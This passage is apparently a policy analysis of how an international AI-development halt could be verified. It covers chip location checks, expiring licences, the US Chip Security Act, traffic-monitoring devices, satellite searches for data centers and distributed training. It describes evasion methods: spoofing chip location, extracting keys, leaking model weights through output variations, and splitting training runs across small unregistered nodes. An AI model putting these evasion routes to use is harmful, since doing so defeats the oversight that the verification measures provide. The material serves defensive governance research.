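A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The true distance is usually much shorter, since cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer than it is, because the signal's speed is limited.

IAPS tried this on real network measurements with a server in Osaka. A signal from a Tokyo data center took 4.7 milliseconds one way, which limits the distance to 933 kilometres and makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 4,848 kilometres. The second result gives investigators a reason to look, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in China.

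A radio or laser link could carry signals faster than fibre, since light in a vacuum covers 300,000 kilometres a second. Inspectors could use that speed in the formula to be safe, but more honest owners would then fail the test. The limit for the Tokyo chip would rise to 1,400 kilometres, enough to reach Shanghai. Brass and Aarne think this might cause false alarms in more than half of cases.

A system for verifying chip locations would be cheap. One estimate is that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The higher figure is about the price of 400 H100s.

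### Where location checks fall short

These checks suit export controls better than a halt. Customs officials want to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country, and an error of a few hundred kilometres often doesn't matter. Under a halt, a chip could break the rules by moving from a registered data center to an unregistered one across town. Even the best methods have a median error of just under 10 kilometres, and they need many nearby servers to achieve that. Some of those servers would have to be in China, where the authorities could interfere with them. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

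The method also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it from a chip could install it in another machine at the registered address, and that machine would answer every challenge while the real chip worked elsewhere. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a chip by the physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

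Some older chips can't respond to these checks because they lack the necessary security hardware, and an owner can simply disconnect a newer one. When a chip on the register doesn't respond, inspectors have a useful warning and can ask to see it, but they learn nothing new if the chip went missing years ago.

A state that physically holds the chips is the hardest opponent, because it has laboratories to attack the hardware, has all the time it needs, and may not care about being caught. Brass and Aarne expect location checks to deter most companies, but accept that a determined and sophisticated adversary could probably get around them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against tampering by states as an unsolved problem.

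### Licences that expire

A chip could also be designed to stop working unless someone renews its permission. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, includes this idea. They argue that export controls must be very broad to work on their own, and that broad controls hurt American companies and encourage other countries to build supply chains without those companies. Security features on the chips would allow narrower rules. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) describes the scheme as one in which a government or an international regulator would issue licences and renew them periodically. Refusing a renewal would cut off the owner's ability to train models.

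During a halt, expiring licences would stop hidden chips without inspectors having to find them, which sampling and location checks cannot do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one version in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence runs out. A stolen cluster of 10,000 chips would then do the work of 100 chips at full speed.

But today's chips have no such lock. Ansari cites an estimate by the CNAS team that full on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. China could also make chips without a lock. Many governments would refuse to buy chips that a foreign power could switch off, although some proposals would require a group of governments to approve any shutdown.

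### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have focused on the more modest goal of tracking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export. Legis1 reports that the department would have 180 days to impose the requirement, while an August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year.

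The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to an article republished by Sen. Jim Banks's office. The chip bill had still not become law in early December. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) describes Banks urging the Senate to pass the defence bill with its export-control measures, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a hearing on 3 December.

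The law might not lead to timed signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would also accept facility inspections or company statements. Smugglers have already learned to defeat paperwork and occasional visits.

Industry and supporters disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement tracking. Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about his account. Supporters point out that Nvidia's chips already contain a suitable key, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a rollout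 could take as little as six months. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) mentions Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Owners choose whether to install it, so a smuggler could leave it out.

Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly argues that attackers could exploit the new feature. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. That clause also means the bill would not create the expiring licences that could disable a hidden cluster.

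China has objected too. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If China joined a halt, it might accept location checks that applied equally to chips in the United States, but it would still want proof that the software did nothing else.

### Checking chips from outside

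Rival governments can't easily trust a chip that reports on itself, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds other sources of evidence to Shavit's logs. It describes six layers of checks. One uses features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

They doubt that current chips are secure enough for the first layer. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Replacing four million faulty H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

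Separate devices avoid much of this, because inspectors could fit them to chips already in use. Some would record samples of the data that chips exchange. Others would measure electricity use, which inspectors could compare with the jobs the owner declared. If those jobs accounted for only 70 percent of the electricity, for example, the owner would have to explain the rest. This evidence is less exact than a log on the chip, so inspectors might miss a small forbidden job. Precise monitoring might also require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

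In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a more specific design through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their device would sit on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. It would send inspectors hashes of all the traffic, and the owner would keep the originals. If inspectors later questioned some of the traffic, the owner would have to produce data that matched the hashes and show which declared job it came from. The device would also rewrite unused parts of each data packet and even out the timing, since an owner could hide messages in either. Both sides could watch its output through passive splitters in the fiber, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

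The design is meant to stop an owner from getting a secretly trained model out of the building. It does not stop the training itself, and it only works if guards or cameras ensure that nobody carries the model out on a drive. The design also has a large leak. AI models' answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and an owner could hide data in these variations. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and recent work suggests that this is possible with little loss of speed.

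Nobody has built the device yet, though the team thinks a few engineers could make a demonstration version within months. Most of the other technology is at a similar stage or further behind. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that physical inspections are possible now and that timed location checks need only engineering work. The mechanisms a treaty would need most all still need research: proof of what a chip trained, tamper-resistant counters of its operations, and built-in off-switches.

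The Oxford design doesn't cover undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues include them, but mainly rely on tracking chips from the factory, locks that disable unlicensed hardware, and people who might reveal a secret site. They note that a cheater will choose whichever part of the system is easiest to evade. Better checks on declared chips would therefore do little to restrain a government that already had enough hidden ones.

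## Finding undeclared data centers and scattered clusters

Hidden chips still need a building, electricity, cooling and staff, so inspectors who can't trace the chips through records can look for the site instead. Large sites are hard to disguise, but sites quickly become harder to detect as they get smaller, and a cheat could split one training run among many small ones.

### What gives a data center away

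Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment in proportion to its computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Some sites lack one of these features even though nobody is hiding them. For example, Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

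Construction is easier to see in satellite images than operation is. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study published by the Federation of American Scientists, compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's press releases. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. Because little changes on the outside once a site is running, the study finds satellite images better for following known projects than for finding unknown ones.

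Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the signs weaken with size. The last column assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Satellite search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large outdoor arrays | Works |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | Unreliable |
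| 100 | 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Fails |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Its cooling towers would be unusual for a building that small, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have them. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

Data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records. They use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low, and the number above 100 kilowatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors would also need local electricity companies to share their records, and a site that generates its own power wouldn't appear in them.

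The claim that satellites can detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts rests on one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). With only four small sites, and none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. None of the owners had tried to hide their sites, either. A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. The United States has millions of commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag thousands of them.

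A site with 10,000 chips, just small enough to escape a satellite search, would need most of a year for a 10^26 FLOP training run, so it would be slow to match the larger runs of 2025. MIRI's timetable has inspectors watching clusters of 1,000 chips by day ten, but satellites would be little help in finding undeclared clusters of that size.

### What open sources have located

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners but had located the sites of only 15 percent. That figure is now out of date, as Epoch estimates that its catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch lists 96 sites, the largest with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s.

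This is impressive for a group that relies mainly on public documents and commercial satellite images, but most of the owners had announced their sites or applied for permits. Epoch's researchers found some Amazon data centers in Mississippi by learning the county from the *New York Times* and then searching images of it for buildings that looked like Amazon's. They would have no such lead for a secret site. The catalogue also concentrates on the United States and on large sites, and Epoch warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

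Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, so a "traced" chip is one that a known company probably owns, though Epoch may not know which building it is in. Untraced chips aren't necessarily hidden. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China as a whole, and many of the others belong to smaller companies that it doesn't track individually.

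### Sites hidden on purpose

Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. The simplest disguise is an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. An underground site would be harder to see, but someone would have to excavate it or adapt a mine.

Data centers on the seabed have also caused concern, because Microsoft ran a sealed capsule of 864 servers off Orkney for two years and a Chinese company now operates capsules commercially. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines what it would take to put 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. It finds power and cooling manageable but repairs very difficult. Faults interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s about once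 every three hours, and common repairs involve unplugging or cleaning a connection by hand.

Satellites probably couldn't detect the heat from an underwater data center in open coastal water. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up its hum, which would resemble that of ships and wind farms. Construction would be much easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could build such a site but would find an underground or disguised one easier.

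### Informers, spies and inspectors

Whistleblowers, spies and surprise inspections don't depend on what satellites can see. A large project involves many people who might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and neither count includes the builders, electricians and suppliers. Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower programme needs no new technology, so states could start one immediately. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspections.

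Nobody knows how well this would work against a secret AI project. A government could use a small team of loyal, closely watched staff. As AI systems take over more of the research, the team could shrink further, although someone would still have to build and maintain the site.

Surprise inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, which let the United States and Russia visit each other's sites up to 18 times a year. MIRI's draft provides for 20 inspections a year, which would be enough to follow up good tips but far too few to search a country's warehouses at random.

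### Splitting a run among small sites

A cheat could also avoid building a large site by using distributed training, in which separate groups of chips, called nodes, train one model together over slow connections.

Ordinary training is badly suited to scattered clusters. Many copies of the model train on different data at the same time, and after every step they combine their adjustments to the weights. For a very large model, each copy may have to send more than a terabyte per step, so data centers use links thousands of times faster than home broadband. A newer family of methods called DiLoCo lets each copy train alone for many steps before the copies average their changes. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried this on two machines that combined their results every 500 steps. Traffic between the machines fell from over 10 terabytes to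 about 100 gigabytes.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, simulated how far a cheat could take this approach. Rahman assumed that every node stays within the 16-chip limit for unregistered clusters, that nodes communicate over ordinary broadband, and that the run can last two years. A node of 16 H100s would use roughly 20 kilowatts, a fifth of the power of the smallest site in the table above.

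Efficiency falls as the number of nodes grows, mainly because averaging works less well with more copies of the model. Two copies may find good but different solutions, and their average can be worse than either. The copies also drift apart while they train separately, but this reduces efficiency by only 2 to 10 percent.

Limited memory also makes training across scattered nodes less efficient. Each node must normally hold a whole copy of the model, so the model has to be small. A long run then trains this small model on far more data than it can use well. Several nodes can split a larger model between them, but they must constantly exchange intermediate results over the internet. They have to compress these results, which makes the training less accurate.

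| Size of run (FLOP) | Nodes | Hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The run sizes already allow for the losses from splitting the work. The last column also allows for the model being too small.

Breaking MIRI's 10^24 limit this way would be cheap, but the result would be no better than models that anyone can already download. The $31 million run would take two years and produce a model equivalent to one trained with about twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3. The largest run would cost over 120 times as much as the middle one, but its model would be equivalent to one given only about three times as much ordinary training. It would also need about 75,000 H100s, which could do 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training in about eight days if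 they were in a single data center.

Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. The simulation supports a weaker claim, because its 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is about what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. But better training methods would get more out of the same compute, and Rahman considers the adjustment for small models too harsh in mild cases.

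The figures become less certain as the runs get larger. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than the largest simulated run. The estimates of lost efficiency come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman assumes that the cheat has enough good training data and escapes detection for two years. But Covenant-72B did better than predicted with the simulator's original settings, and companies such as Google are still improving the methods.

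Scattered chips are much better suited to running existing models than training new ones, because separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, running a model produced about 100,000 times less traffic between machines than training one. If each copy needs eight chips, the 34 nodes in the middle row could run 68 AI researchers with almost no loss from being in separate places.

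### A limit on memory

MIRI's 16-chip limit originally counted only computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a node could stay under the limit and still hold a fairly large model. MIRI's draft now requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes. Rahman's paper, published a month later, gives the same increase in nodes but puts the extra cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about 50 percent. In the simulation, the limit would not raise the cost of 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP runs, because the cheapest arrangements for them already comply with it.

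The change helps mainly by requiring more nodes, which means more purchases, more technicians and more places where something could go wrong. MIRI argues that a cheater would need tens of thousands of nodes and couldn't be sure that every technician would stay silent. This argument is persuasive for the largest runs, even at Rahman's lower figure of 4,706 nodes, but less so for a 10^25 FLOP run, which would need about 170 nodes under the memory limit. A small, trusted crew might manage that many over two years.

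Rahman expects internet monitoring to help little, because the traffic is encrypted and each node needs less bandwidth than an ordinary household has. Slowing everyone's broadband would be more effective, but the harm to the public would be unacceptable. Rahman instead recommends chip registries with location checks, surprise inspections, investigation of large purchases, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling.

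Finding one node might not be enough. A cluster below the registration limit is legal by itself, so inspectors would have to prove that it was working with others. The newest methods also keep a training run going when some nodes drop out, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites in a network together.

### Could inspectors find a hidden site?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centers to fail before the rest of a halt, because better training methods would let violators use smaller sites. If methods improve threefold a year, in two years about 1,100 chips could do what takes 10,000 today. Satellites would probably notice the larger site now, but the smaller one would look like a hospital or hotel.

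Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think that even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One version of their plan relies on special monitoring hardware in data centers and a shared facility that both sides trust. This would show what happens at known sites, so it doesn't address Koopmanschap and Barten's worry about unknown ones.

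MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that a distributed operation could stay secret. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful that searches would find hidden sites. They rely on whistleblowers and chip tracking, and use satellite images, public information and inspections only as supplements. Satellites and inspectors, they argue, would struggle to find a well-guarded hidden site or training spread over many small clusters.

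The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people would reveal what they know, and MIRI's own researcher, Rahman, is less confident about this than MIRI is in its public argument. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups, but gives them a low rating against states because a programme run by one government can't easily reach people working on another's secret project. Rahman gives registries and surprise inspections only a medium rating against states. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than published research suggests, but the agencies don't publish what they can detect.
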